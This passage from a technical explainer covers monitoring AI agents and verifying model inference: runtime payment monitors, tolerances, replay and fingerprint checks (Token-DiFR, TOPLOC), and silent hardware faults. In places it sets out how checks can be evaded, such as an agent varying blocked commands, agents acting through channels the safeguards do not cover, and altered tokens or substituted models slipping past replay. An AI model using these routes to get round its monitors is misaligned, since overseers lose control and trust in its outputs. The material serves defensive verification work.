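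Before releasing a payment, the monitor can check that the account is on the supplier list, the invoice is unpaid and the balance is sufficient. The result can become outdated before the payment takes effect. If the balance is €5,000 and the assistant submits two payments of €4,200 at the same moment, both pass if neither check accounts for the other payment. To prevent this, the monitor has to finish checking and releasing one payment before it checks the next, or reserve the money during the check. A unique reference number for each payment lets the bank recognise and ignore a repeated command.

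After the action, the monitor can read back the resulting state. For the paper supplier's invoice, it should check the bank's own records, not the assistant's report, for exactly one payment of €4,200 to the account ending in 31. Reading back reveals failed and duplicate payments, but only in the records the monitor reads. To notice an unexpected fee, the monitor has to compare the whole account before and after the payment. The records may also take time to update, so a missing payment does not prove that the command failed.

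Some systems let a monitor check an effect before it becomes final. A database transaction groups several changes and keeps them provisional until the software confirms or cancels all of them. When an assistant updates a supplier's record, the monitor can inspect the new record inside the transaction and cancel the update if anything else has changed. This catches side effects that are not visible in the command.

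Actions outside the database are harder to reverse. A company can hold outgoing payments until the evening and cancel any that look wrong, but once a payment has left, the company can only ask for a refund. It also cannot unsend an email, so only a check before release can prevent the effects of such actions.

### How variation adds up over many attempts

An agent that follows a rule in a test may break it on another run with the same input, because its commands vary. Even a rare violation becomes likely when the agent acts often enough. Suppose 0.1% of attempts break a rule and the monitor misses 5% of those violations. The chance that a given attempt is a missed violation is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. Over 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one missed violation is

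1 − (1 − 0.00005)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

Over 100,000 attempts, the chance that the monitor misses at least one violation is more than 99%. To keep that chance below 1% over 10,000 attempts, the monitor could miss only about 0.1% of violations.

The calculation assumes that one attempt reveals nothing about the next, which is often untrue. An agent may keep trying after the monitor blocks it. If the monitor has an independent 5% chance of missing each forbidden request, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is about 64%. An exact rule always gives the same verdict on an identical command, so repeating a blocked command does not help the agent. Retrying is more likely to work if the agent varies the command, or if the monitor is a language model whose verdicts vary. An operator can limit this risk by stopping the task after a few rejections.

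Attempts may also share a hidden weakness in the monitor. Rushby gives a formula for the probability that a system survives n attempts without failure:

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ,

where q is the probability that the system has no fault at all and p is the chance of failure per attempt if it has one. Suppose an operator is 90% confident that the monitor has no gap. If there is one, each attempt has a 0.05% chance of getting a violation through it. The average chance per attempt is again 0.00005, but the chance of at least one missed violation in 10,000 attempts is now about 10% instead of 39%. It stays near 10% however long the system runs. If the gap does exist, however, the operator should expect about five missed violations.

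### When prevention is guaranteed

Ferrando proves that, under certain conditions, a monitor can keep every completed effect within a safety rule. The rule holds at the start because nothing has happened yet. A blocked action changes nothing, and the monitor releases an action only if the rule would still hold afterwards, so the rule holds after every action. For systems that keep moving while the monitor decides, the proof also needs a fallback and a prediction. The table shows what the conditions mean for the vehicle and the invoice assistant.

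| Condition | Vehicle | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Every channel passes the monitor | no other program can operate the accelerator | the assistant has no other way to log in to the bank |
| The fallback is safe | hard braking does not cause a different crash | holding a payment does no serious harm |
| The decision arrives in time | braking starts early enough for the vehicle to stop | the bank waits for the verdict, and the balance does not change in between |
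| The world model is right | the brakes achieve 5 m/s² | the supplier list is correct |

These conditions also determine what to do when the monitor cannot approve or reject an action, for example because the supplier database is offline. Ferrando distinguishes systems that fail open, which release the action, from systems that fail closed, which block it. Failing closed suits most payments, which can be held. But a vehicle keeps moving during the delay, so its monitor needs a backup manoeuvre that it can start without further information.

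The monitor and the fallback also need protection from the system they control, because a correct rule is of little use if the assistant can edit the monitor's program. Sha requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt either of them. Ferrando's system limits the information each monitor receives, but it does not isolate malicious code that runs in the same process.

Checking every action an agent takes is difficult because agents can act through many programs, and each new tool may open another channel. In 2026, AI developers reported that some agents had reached outside systems through channels the safeguards did not cover. For the invoice assistant, the company can close the most obvious gap by giving the bank password only to the monitor, so the assistant can propose payments but not make them.

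## How large a numerical difference to accept

A monitor can apply exact rules to invoices and accounts, but it usually needs a tolerance when it compares two sets of computed numbers. Unless the operator has made the system repeatable, its logits or forecasts will differ slightly from those of a reference, even when both were computed correctly.

### Absolute and relative tolerance

Numerical software usually treats two numbers a and b as equal if

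|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol · |b|.

The allowed difference is the sum of the absolute tolerance, atol, which is a fixed amount, and the relative tolerance, rtol, which is a share of the reference value b. If both tolerances are 0.01 and b is 20, the allowance is 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21. A delivered value of 20.15 passes because it is off by 0.15, and 20.30 fails because it is off by 0.30.

The relative part is needed because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. Near zero, a relative tolerance alone would allow almost no difference, so the absolute part is needed too. But the absolute part can be too loose there. If the reference value is 0.001, a delivered value of 0.009 passes, although it is nine times as large.

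Tests of GPU kernels often set both tolerances to 0.01. Nagaitsev, Grbcic and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing PyTorch Inference with LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, used these settings with KernelBench, a benchmark in which language models rewrite AI programs to run faster. In their version of the formula, b is the output of the rewritten program, so the test allows a slightly larger difference when that output is too large than when it is too small. If the original program returns 100 and the rewritten one returns 101.02, the difference is 1.02 and the allowance is 1.0202, so the rewritten program passes. If b were the original output, the allowance would be 1.01 and the rewritten program would fail the test.

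These settings can also allow a switch to a coarser number format. Rounding a number to the 16-bit format FP16 normally changes it by at most 0.05%, and to bfloat16 by at most 0.4%. A tolerance of 1% leaves a lot of room for these errors to grow during a calculation. Nagaitsev and colleagues acknowledge that their test lets programs switch to FP16 on some tasks. They allowed this because the earlier solutions they wanted to compare with had done the same. On a set of 30 tasks, their best method made programs 2.88 times as fast on average. When they excluded every solution that reduced precision, the average fell to 2.12. A provider that had promised FP32 could save money by making the same switch and still pass the test.

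### Bounds from theory and thresholds from measurement

A better tolerance is based on how large benign rounding differences can be. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) estimate these differences in *TAO*, which presents a system for checking outsourced neural network computations. They use both the theory of rounding and measurements on several GPUs.

In theory, each addition rounds its result by at most a fraction u of its size, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in FP32. If a program adds up a list of numbers xᵢ in k additions, the total error is at most

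ku / (1 − ku) · Σ|xᵢ|.

Suppose the list has 4,096 numbers, some positive and some negative, with an average size of 0.25. Their sizes add up to 1,024, so the bound is about 0.25. This bound is sound, meaning that no correct calculation can exceed it, but it is very loose, because an error that large would require nearly every addition to round as badly as possible in the same direction.

Rounding errors usually cancel to a large extent. Yao and colleagues therefore also calculate a probabilistic bound, which assumes that the errors are independent and have a mean of zero. This bound replaces ku with roughly 4u√k and holds with probability at least 99.93%. In the example, the bound falls from 0.25 to about 0.016.

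For the measurements, they ran each model on 50 inputs and on four types of Nvidia GPU: the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100. They compared the results of every operation, such as a single matrix multiplication, between each pair of GPU types. One operation produces many numbers, so they sorted the differences by size and recorded the median, the largest and a series of other percentiles. They set the threshold for each percentile at three times the highest value across all inputs and GPU pairs. A result passes only if its differences stay below the threshold at every percentile.

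Using several percentiles makes the test much stricter. Suppose the median difference in the calibration set is 0.000001 and the largest is 0.00002, which gives thresholds of 0.000003 and 0.00006. If someone alters a result so that every number is off by 0.00005, the result passes the test for the largest difference but fails the test for the median.

For two language models, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the measured differences were typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. In BERT-large, 80% of the measured differences were no larger than about 10⁻⁶, while most of the bounds were around 10⁻³. But for ResNet-152, which classifies images, the measured differences and the bounds were both around 10⁻⁵.

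Yao and colleagues also tested how much a dishonest operator could achieve within each tolerance. They altered intermediate results by amounts the check would accept and counted how often the model switched to an answer they had chosen in advance. The ranges in the table cover chosen answers from close runners-up to very unlikely ones.

| Model | Worst-case bound | Probabilistic bound | Measured thresholds |
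|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4–12.6% | 0.6–2.4% | 0% |

The measured thresholds still worked when the researchers tripled them. They also caused no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs of each model, although that result is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 0.3% per run.

The main weakness of measured thresholds is their dependence on calibration. A new type of GPU, kernel or software library can produce larger differences than any in the calibration set, and the monitor would then reject honest results until someone repeated the measurements. Theoretical bounds don't have this problem, but they fail for coarse number formats because the formula works only if ku is less than 1. If a program rounds every partial sum to bfloat16, u is about 0.004, and ku for the list of 4,096 numbers is about 16. TAO's tests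 used FP32, so they provide little evidence about models that run in bfloat16.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

A rounding difference in one operation changes the input of every later one, so a worst-case bound for a whole model would have to combine the bounds of thousands of operations and would be far too loose to use. TAO avoids this by finding the first operation on which two runs disagree.

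The operator runs the model and publishes hashes of the model, the input and the output. Anyone who doubts the result can run the model again and open a dispute if the outputs differ by more than the measured thresholds. The operator then splits the model's sequence of operations into parts and commits to the results at the end of each part. The challenger identifies the first part whose results differ by more than the thresholds, and the operator splits that part again. They repeat this until one operation is left.

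Suppose a model has eight operations and the operator has altered the sixth. The two sides locate their disagreement by repeatedly halving the range of operations. They agree on the result after operation 4 but not after operation 8, so the problem lies in operations 5 to 8. They disagree after operation 6, which leaves operations 5 and 6. They agree after operation 5, so the dispute is about operation 6. Both sides accept the input to that operation, so only the rounding inside it matters.

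The tested models, which also included the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-5, had between 1,000 and 5,000 operations. Halving took 11 to 13 rounds and required the challenger to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as running the model once.

If any number in the disputed result lies outside the theoretical bound, a calculation settles the dispute. Otherwise, a committee repeats the operation and votes on whether the result is within the measured thresholds. The vote is reliable only if most committee members are honest.

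A dispute requires data from inside the system, including the model's weights, its sequence of operations and the intermediate results, which a monitor at the output interface doesn't have. If the provider delivers logits and the monitor has a reference, the monitor can compare the final numbers but cannot trace a discrepancy to its source. Yao and colleagues designed TAO for models whose weights are public and for cases where authorised checkers can repeat the computation.

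### When close numbers lead to different decisions

A tolerance makes sense for quantities such as a forecast temperature, where a small error does little harm, but not for account numbers. If the right account ends in 31, paying one ending in 32 is just as wrong as paying one ending in 86. The same is true of tokens, because their numbers in the vocabulary have no useful relation to their meaning.

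Small differences also cause problems when a program turns a continuous number into a decision. Suppose a company holds an invoice for review if its fraud score is at least 0.5, and two correct programs score the same invoice 0.4999999 and 0.5000001. The difference is within any reasonable tolerance, but the first program pays the invoice and the second holds it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that when programs base decisions on comparisons of finite-precision results, nothing can guarantee that they will decide consistently.

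Rounding the scores before comparing them doesn't help, because it only moves the point at which the programs can disagree. To one decimal place, both scores in the example become 0.5, but 0.4499999 and 0.4500001 become 0.4 and 0.5.

A language model makes a comparison of this kind every time it chooses a token. With the KernelBench settings, a logit of 20 can change by about 0.2 and still pass. Cooper and colleagues found that the gap between the top two tokens is below 0.1 at about 1% of steps. Two sets of logits can therefore agree within the tolerance at every step and still produce different texts.

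Yao and colleagues suggest that all parties agree in advance on a fixed rule for near-ties, such as taking the token that comes first in alphabetical order, and they expect honest runs to then make the same choice. However, the rule still needs a limit for what counts as a near-tie. If the limit is a gap of 0.1, the gap may be 0.0999 in one run, where the rule applies, and 0.1001 in another, where it does not. A monitor with a reference can instead accept either token at a near-tie. Some replay methods use token-level scores based on this idea.

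The company can make the fraud check safer by sending invoices with scores between 0.49 and 0.51 to a person. Two correct programs may still differ on whether a score of 0.49 falls in this range, but then one would pay the invoice and the other would send it to a person. Rounding could no longer make one program pay an invoice that the other holds.

### Voting among redundant runs

Another approach is to run a computation several times, or with several independently written programs, and accept the majority result. When results only have to match within a tolerance, it can be unclear which result has the majority.

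Suppose three runs return 1.00, 1.08 and 1.16, and the tolerance is 0.1. The first agrees with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third differ by 0.16, so agreement within a tolerance is not transitive. A voting program that starts with the first two runs could find a majority and return 1.00, while one that starts with the last two could find a majority and return 1.16.

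Taking the median solves this problem for numbers. Here the median is 1.08 regardless of the order of comparison, and a single faulty run cannot push it outside the range of the other two. Texts and account numbers have no meaningful median.

The same property can hide a gradual change. If a company compares each new version of its software only with the previous one, ten updates that each add 0.08 will all pass, and the result will drift from 1.00 to 1.80. A comparison with the original version would detect the drift at the second update.

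Voting also works poorly if the runs make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested 27 independently written versions of the same program. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They collected 48 programs from various combinations of agent, model and programming language, and ran each on the same million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

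Voting still reduced the average number of failed inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. If the programs had failed independently, the average for three would have been less than one. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, which is more than the average for a single program. The experiment gives little information about disagreements due to rounding, because every agent received the same function for comparing numbers.

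Repeated runs of one model are less diverse than programs written by different agents. A vote among repeated runs would not have corrected Gemini's eight matching errors in Bank-World. Running everything two or three times also doubles or triples the compute.

### Faults as small as a rounding step

No tolerance can separate a fault from benign variation if both change the result by the same amount. Chen (2026) demonstrated this in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* for models that use 8-bit integers to save memory and time. These models store each weight as an integer and a scale. With a scale of 0.02, for example, the integer 57 represents 1.14.

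Computers add integers exactly as long as the total is not too large, so the order of addition doesn't matter. Two correct kernels can differ only in the last stage, where they multiply the total by the scales and round it to bfloat16. Chen had proposed seven checks for deciding whether two kernels are interchangeable, but run them only on kernels that presumably worked.

To find out what the checks could detect, Chen introduced faults into the calculations of 196 layers of Qwen3-1.7B. The experiment covered 8,232 combinations of layer, fault, severity and type of scale. Five kinds of fault, such as storing the scale with too few digits, affected the last stage. For four of them, no check raised an alarm in any of 4,704 tests. The fault left the output unchanged in many of these tests, but the imprecise scale, for example, changed it in 439.

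The checks missed these faults because none of them moved a number by more than one step, which is the distance to the next value that bfloat16 can represent. For example, a fault might turn 18.25 into 18.375. Two correct kernels can also differ by one step if they multiply by the scales in a different order. A tolerance of one step therefore accepts both the fault and the benign difference, and a tolerance of zero rejects both.

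The checks worked well for larger errors. When Chen gave two kernels different input data, at least one output number moved by 68 to 35,571 steps in about two-thirds of the tests. Comparing the inputs directly caught every case.

Chen removes the benign difference by allowing only powers of two as scales. Multiplying a binary number by a power of two moves its point without changing its digits, just as multiplying by 100 does in decimal. The kernel then loses no digits when it applies the scales, so their order doesn't matter. In the example, the scale of 0.02 would become 1/64, or about 0.0156, and the integer would change from 57 to 73 so that it still represents about 1.14.

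With these scales, two widely used kernels gave identical results in all 196 layers of Qwen3-1.7B and all 252 layers of Qwen3-8B, up from 8 and 10 layers with the original scales. The generated texts also matched for all eight test prompts on models of three sizes, whereas none had matched before.

A monitor can then require exact equality. This check caught one of the faults, which rounded results towards zero instead of to the nearest value, in all 494 tests where the fault changed the output. Some of the other faults became harmless. For instance, storing the scale with fewer digits changes nothing if the scale is a power of two.

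The new scales had little effect on the quality of the models. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by between −0.28% and +0.48%. The integers have to be recalculated from the original weights as well. When Chen changed only the scales in an earlier experiment, perplexity rose by 157%. The evidence covers one family of models, one pair of kernels and one type of GPU, so it doesn't show whether the results would match across different types of GPU.

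### Silent hardware faults

A damaged chip can return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Error-correcting memory protects stored data but not the circuits that do the arithmetic. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) summarises field data from Meta, which found silent corruption on about 1 in 1,000 machines. It also reports that operators of large AI training runs can expect such an event every one to two weeks. At Meta's rate, a cluster of 2,000 machines would have an 86% chance of containing at least one affected machine.

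These figures are counts of machines and events, so they don't show what share of a model's responses is wrong. The patterns of corruption in data-centre GPUs also remain underexplored, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites evidence from commercial training runs that defective hardware can introduce subtle numerical errors without causing a visible failure.

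A server can check its own matrix multiplications with checksums, a method that Huang and Abraham introduced in 1984. To check whether C is the product of A and B, it multiplies A by the row sums of B and compares the result with the row sums of C. This is Freivalds' test with a list of ones in place of the random list, so it suits accidental faults better than deliberate faults. Rounding makes the totals differ even on healthy hardware, so the server has to accept differences up to some threshold, and *V-ABFT* (2026) describes choosing that threshold as the key challenge.

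The traditional threshold comes from a worst-case bound that is unusable for long sums in bfloat16. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, therefore measured the benign differences directly. He ran 20,000 multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on one GPU and recorded about 80 million row differences. He then extrapolated from the largest differences to a threshold that should give one false alarm per million multiplications, a rate too low to measure with only 20,000.

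Khosla then flipped single bits in the finished results.

| Flipped bit | Effect on the number | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | changes plus to minus or the reverse | 156 of 200 |
| Exponent | multiplies or divides it by a power of two | 304 of 400 |
| One of the first four binary digits after the leading one | changes it by about 3% to 49% | 10 of 200 |
| One of the last three binary digits | changes it by about 0.4% to 3% | 0 of 200 |

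Before collecting any data, Khosla had set a target of catching 90% of exponent faults. The check caught 76%.

The threshold for accepting a difference as rounding explains most of these results. Most numbers in the product lay between −40 and 40. Rounding each row's 4,096 numbers typically made the two totals differ by about 1.5, but a false alarm could occur in any of a multiplication's 4,096 rows, so the threshold had to be much higher, at about 13. The check therefore catches a fault that turns 20 into −20, which changes the total by 40, but misses one that turns 5 into −5, which changes it by only 10. Flipping one of the last three bits of 20 changes it by at most about 0.6, which is less than the usual rounding difference, and a threshold low enough to catch this would cause constant false alarms. Flipping four such bits at once did not make the fault easier to catch.

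A threshold that adapts to the data may catch more of the large faults. *V-ABFT* sets its threshold from the variance of the numbers in the matrices. In its tests, it caught every flip in the top five exponent bits of bfloat16 numbers without a false alarm, and slowed the multiplications by about 12% on average. This result is not directly comparable with Khosla's figure of 76%, which covers all eight exponent bits and comes from different data.

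The software also has to handle results that are not finite numbers. Some exponent faults produce an invalid value, and comparing it with a threshold always returns false, so a simple test raises no alarm. Khosla made this mistake in his own analysis, and it hid up to 14% of the faults in some settings until he corrected it.

Artificial bit flips may not resemble real faults, and the evidence from damaged hardware is less encouraging. Khosla cites *Understanding silent data corruption in LLM training* (2025), in which Jeffrey Ma, Hengzhi Pei and colleagues tested checksums on 15 faulty machines from a production cluster. The checksums missed the corruption on 14 of them, even though the calculations used FP32. The researchers concluded that the errors were small enough to fit within the rounding allowance.

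An exact comparison can catch errors that small, as it did with the faulty memory that Alves and colleagues found, but only if the kernels are deterministic.

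## Replaying an output on a trusted copy of the model

In a replay, the monitor computes which token the reference would have chosen at each position in the delivered text, given the same prompt and preceding tokens. A benign difference early in a reply therefore does not invalidate the rest of the comparison. If the provider's server resolved a near-tie differently at token 103, the reference continues from the provider's choice, and the monitor can still compare the two computations at token 104.

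In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues published a replay method called Token-DiFR, where "DiFR" is short for "divergence from reference". It uses the prompt, the delivered tokens and the seed, and needs no numbers from inside the provider's system.

### The steps of a replay

1. The provider generates a reply from the customer's prompt and an agreed seed.
2. The monitor joins the prompt and the reply and runs the combined text through the reference in a single pass, which gives the reference's logits at every position.
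3. The monitor uses the seed to recreate the random draws at each position and finds the token that the reference would have picked.
4. The monitor scores each delivered token by how far it falls short of the reference's pick, then averages the scores over many tokens.

The single pass is faster than generation. A server generating text must know each token before it can start on the next, so it has to read the model's weights from memory for every new token. In a replay, the whole text is already known, so the GPU processes all the tokens together. Karvonen and colleagues put the gain in throughput at 3 to 5 times in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a model with the help of untrusted computers, reports checks up to 100 times as fast as generation. The gain depends partly on how many requests the provider was already processing together, because requests in a batch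 share each reading of the weights.

Replaying an output in a single pass can produce slightly different logits from those computed during generation, even on identical hardware. Token-DiFR allows for these differences, unlike the exact-match replay that Alves and colleagues use.

### Scoring one token

Token-DiFR relies on the Gumbel-Max trick, which picks the token with the largest total

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

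The random draws gᵢ come from the Gumbel distribution, so each token wins with exactly its assigned probability. Most draws lie between −1 and 3, but about one in a hundred exceeds 4.6, so an unlikely token occasionally wins.

The monitor calculates the same totals from the reference's logits. The score of a delivered token is

score = (largest total) − (total of the delivered token).

Suppose the invoice assistant has written "The invoice has been" and three tokens are possible. The temperature is 1, and the reference gives these totals:

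| Token | Logit | Draw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| paid | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 |
| sent | 4.60 | 0.69 | 5.29 |
| settled | 3.10 | 0.40 | 3.50 |

The reference would pick "paid". If the provider delivered "paid", the score is 0.

Suppose that rounding on the provider's server gave "paid" a logit of 4.99 and "sent" one of 4.61. The totals there were 5.29 and 5.30, so the server delivered "sent". The monitor calculates a score of 5.30 − 5.29 = 0.01, which is small enough to be a benign swap. The logits of the two tokens are 0.40 apart, so the random draws created this near-tie, and greedy decoding would not have had one. If the provider had delivered "settled", the score would be 1.80, which is hard to explain by rounding.

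Before sampling, the server usually discards unlikely tokens, and the monitor applies the same filter to the reference's logits. A token near the cut-off can pass the filter on the provider's server but not on the reference, which gives it an infinite score. This happened to roughly one token in 2,000 in honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B. A single infinite score would make the average of a whole batch infinite, so the monitor clips every score at a maximum. With a maximum of 2, one such token adds only 0.002 to the average of 1,000 tokens.

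The operator uses the calibration set to choose the maximum, for example the value that 99.9% of honest scores stay below. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, a good choice of maximum reduced the number of tokens needed for detection by more than a factor of five.

### How many tokens it takes to find a fault

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. The reference ran on an H200 GPU with the serving program vLLM, in bfloat16 at a temperature of 1.0. Each configuration answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens each, or up to about a million in total.

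Four honest variants used the correct settings on different systems. Three of them used vLLM, on four H200s, one A100 or four A100s. The fourth used an H200 with software from HuggingFace. The researchers also introduced faults on the reference's own type of GPU:

- a copy of the model with its weights rounded to 4 bits
- an 8-bit cache, which stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens more coarsely to save memory
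- a temperature of 1.1
- a wrong seed
- a sampling bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the logits and chose at random among the 2 or 32 highest-scoring tokens

With the correct settings, the delivered token usually matched the reference's token. The match rate was about 99% for both smaller models on every system. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was 99.9% on the reference's own setup, 98% with four GPUs of either type, 97% on one A100 and 95% with HuggingFace's software. The researchers' headline figure of over 98% therefore does not hold for every honest variant.

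Tokens from faulty runs also matched most of the time, at rates of 92% to 93% for the 4-bit copies and 76% to 85% for runs with the wrong seed. This is because at many steps one token is so much more likely than the others that the random draws make no difference. A single token is therefore weak evidence, so the monitor has to average over many.

The researchers measured detection by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of faults caught against the false alarm rate. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every faulty batch scores higher than every honest batch. The table gives the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models.

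| Tokens in a batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.9993 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Detection of the 4-bit copy reached an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, less than a page of text. Reliably detecting an 8-bit cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

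A monitor that must raise few false alarms needs somewhat more text than the table suggests. The researchers also calculated a stricter AUC that counts only false alarm rates below 1% per batch. This AUC was 0.977 for the 4-bit copy with 300 tokens and reached 1.000 only with 1,000 tokens. Even a 1% rate would produce about ten false alarms a day for a monitor that checks a million tokens a day in batches of 1,000.

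### Which differences count as honest

The alarm threshold depends on which runs the operator accepts as honest. When the reference and the provider used the same type and number of GPUs and the same software, Token-DiFR detected every fault on all three models within a few thousand tokens. But the operator may not know the provider's setup, or may want to accept several setups, so Karvonen and colleagues also pooled the scores from different honest systems. Pooling made almost no difference for the two smaller models, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B the temperature change went undetected.

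A slightly higher temperature changes the chosen token mostly when two tokens have nearly equal totals. In the example above, T = 1.1 gives "paid" a total of 5.33 and "sent" 5.36. The server delivers "sent", and the monitor calculates a score of 0.01, the same as for the rounding difference.

Moving Qwen3-30B-A3B to another type of GPU produced much larger scores. On one A100 with the correct settings, one finite score in a thousand exceeded 4.02. On the reference's own type of GPU with the wrong temperature, one in a thousand exceeded 0.21, and the match rate was also higher, at 99% compared with 97%. By these measures, the run with the wrong temperature was closer to the reference than the correct run on the A100, so a threshold on the average score that was loose enough to accept the A100 also accepted the wrong temperature. A simpler check, which ignores the seed and measures only how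 improbable the delivered tokens are, detected the wrong temperature.

Karvonen and colleagues left one honest system, HuggingFace's software, out of the main pool for this model. It ran the same weights and copied vLLM's sampling procedure, but its finite scores averaged 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the 8-bit cache and 0.05 for the 4-bit copy. The researchers could not tell whether the mixture-of-experts design or some detail of the software caused the higher average. When they added the HuggingFace runs to the pool, the 8-bit cache also became difficult to detect, but the monitor still detected the 4-bit copy and the wrong seed.

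The researchers left HuggingFace out because they judged its deviation, which was comparable to that of an 8-bit cache, too large to treat as noise. Nobody had tampered with the software or chosen a wrong setting. The researchers acknowledge that this judgement belongs to the user. A customer who trusted HuggingFace's version and used it as the reference might find vLLM's outputs suspicious. The detection rates for small faults on this model depend on which deviations are treated as noise.

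The researchers suggest making the choice explicit in practice. The operator runs a single reference, introduces the largest acceptable deviation, and sets the threshold from the resulting scores. If that deviation is an 8-bit cache, the monitor will accept outputs from different GPUs if their effect is no larger, but it will also accept outputs from a provider that secretly uses an 8-bit cache.

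### What an average can hide

Averaging works well for faults that affect the whole text slightly, but the simulated sampling bug affected only 1% of tokens. When those tokens were chosen from the two highest-scoring options, the batch average could not separate the bug from honest variation in the pooled test on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers then set all scores below the 99.99th percentile to zero before averaging, so that only extreme ones counted. With 10,000 tokens, this perfectly separated the buggy batches from the honest ones. They recommend running several such scores side by side, because the best way to combine scores depends on the fault.

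A single altered token is harder to detect. Suppose someone changes one token in a batch of 1,000 so that the invoice assistant pays the account ending in 86 instead of the one ending in 31. If the monitor clips scores at 2, the change adds at most 0.002 to the batch's average score.

If the monitor raised an alarm whenever the reference's filter had discarded a delivered token, it would flag about 22% of honest 500-token replies, given the rate of one in 2,000 honest tokens and assuming that such tokens occur independently. Token-DiFR can therefore provide good evidence that a provider used the approved configuration for a batch as a whole, but much weaker evidence about any one reply.

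### Fingerprints from inside the model

A delivered token shows only which token had the highest total score. The numbers the model computes internally contain more information, so some methods require the server to send a short fingerprint of them with the text.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes the fingerprint from the model's last layer, which in Llama-3.1-8B represents each token by 4,096 numbers. Once every 32 tokens, the server selects the 128 largest of these numbers, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. It then finds a polynomial that maps each selected number's position to its value, and sends the coefficients.

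With only two values, 7 at position 3 and 11 at position 5, the polynomial would be 2x + 1, and the server would send the coefficients 2 and 1. The monitor finds the largest values in its own replay and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. At position 3 it gets 7, which agrees with the value in its replay. The server does not have to send the positions, and the fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed for the full set of numbers.

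The monitor rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part that gives a number's rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much. In honest runs on various GPUs and attention kernels, at most 28 exponents differed. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt changed at least 67, and using a different model changed at least 125. The researchers chose the limits after analysing such measurements, so the lack of errors in their tests is weak evidence about other systems. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation. Karvonen and colleagues report that a single fixed threshold fails to detect such small deviations.

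Activation-DiFR compresses the model's internal numbers into a short fingerprint by multiplying them by a random matrix, which the server and the monitor both generate from a shared seed. This can reduce thousands of numbers to eight while roughly preserving the distance between any two sets. The monitor computes a fingerprint from its replay in the same way and measures its distance from the server's. For example, the distance between the two-number fingerprints (1.20, −0.40) and (1.21, −0.38) is about 0.02.

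Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens than Token-DiFR. It detected the 4-bit copies with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. Detecting the 8-bit cache took about 4 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B and up to 20 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Activation-DiFR also sends less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. In the most difficult test, with Qwen3-30B-A3B running on an A100 and the reference on an H200, detecting the 8-bit cache took 7.25 bytes per token with Activation-DiFR and 32 with TOPLOC.

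Neither fingerprint shows that the model sampled the text. A provider could generate a reply with a cheap model, or have a person write it, and then run it through the approved model to obtain a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would save the provider little, because it still has to run the approved model. But a single pass over a finished text takes much less compute than generating it, so some incentive remains. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this substitution. The operators of *INTELLECT-2* combined TOPLOC with separate checks on sampling, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both of their own methods when the stakes are high.

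Other schemes let the monitor avoid a full replay. The server commits to its internal numbers by publishing a short code that fits only those numbers, and later reveals a few that the monitor selects. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this adds 0.97% to the server's running time for a LLaMA2 model, and that the monitor needs no GPU. The paper also states that checking the commitments does not establish where the output came from.

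### Cryptographic proofs

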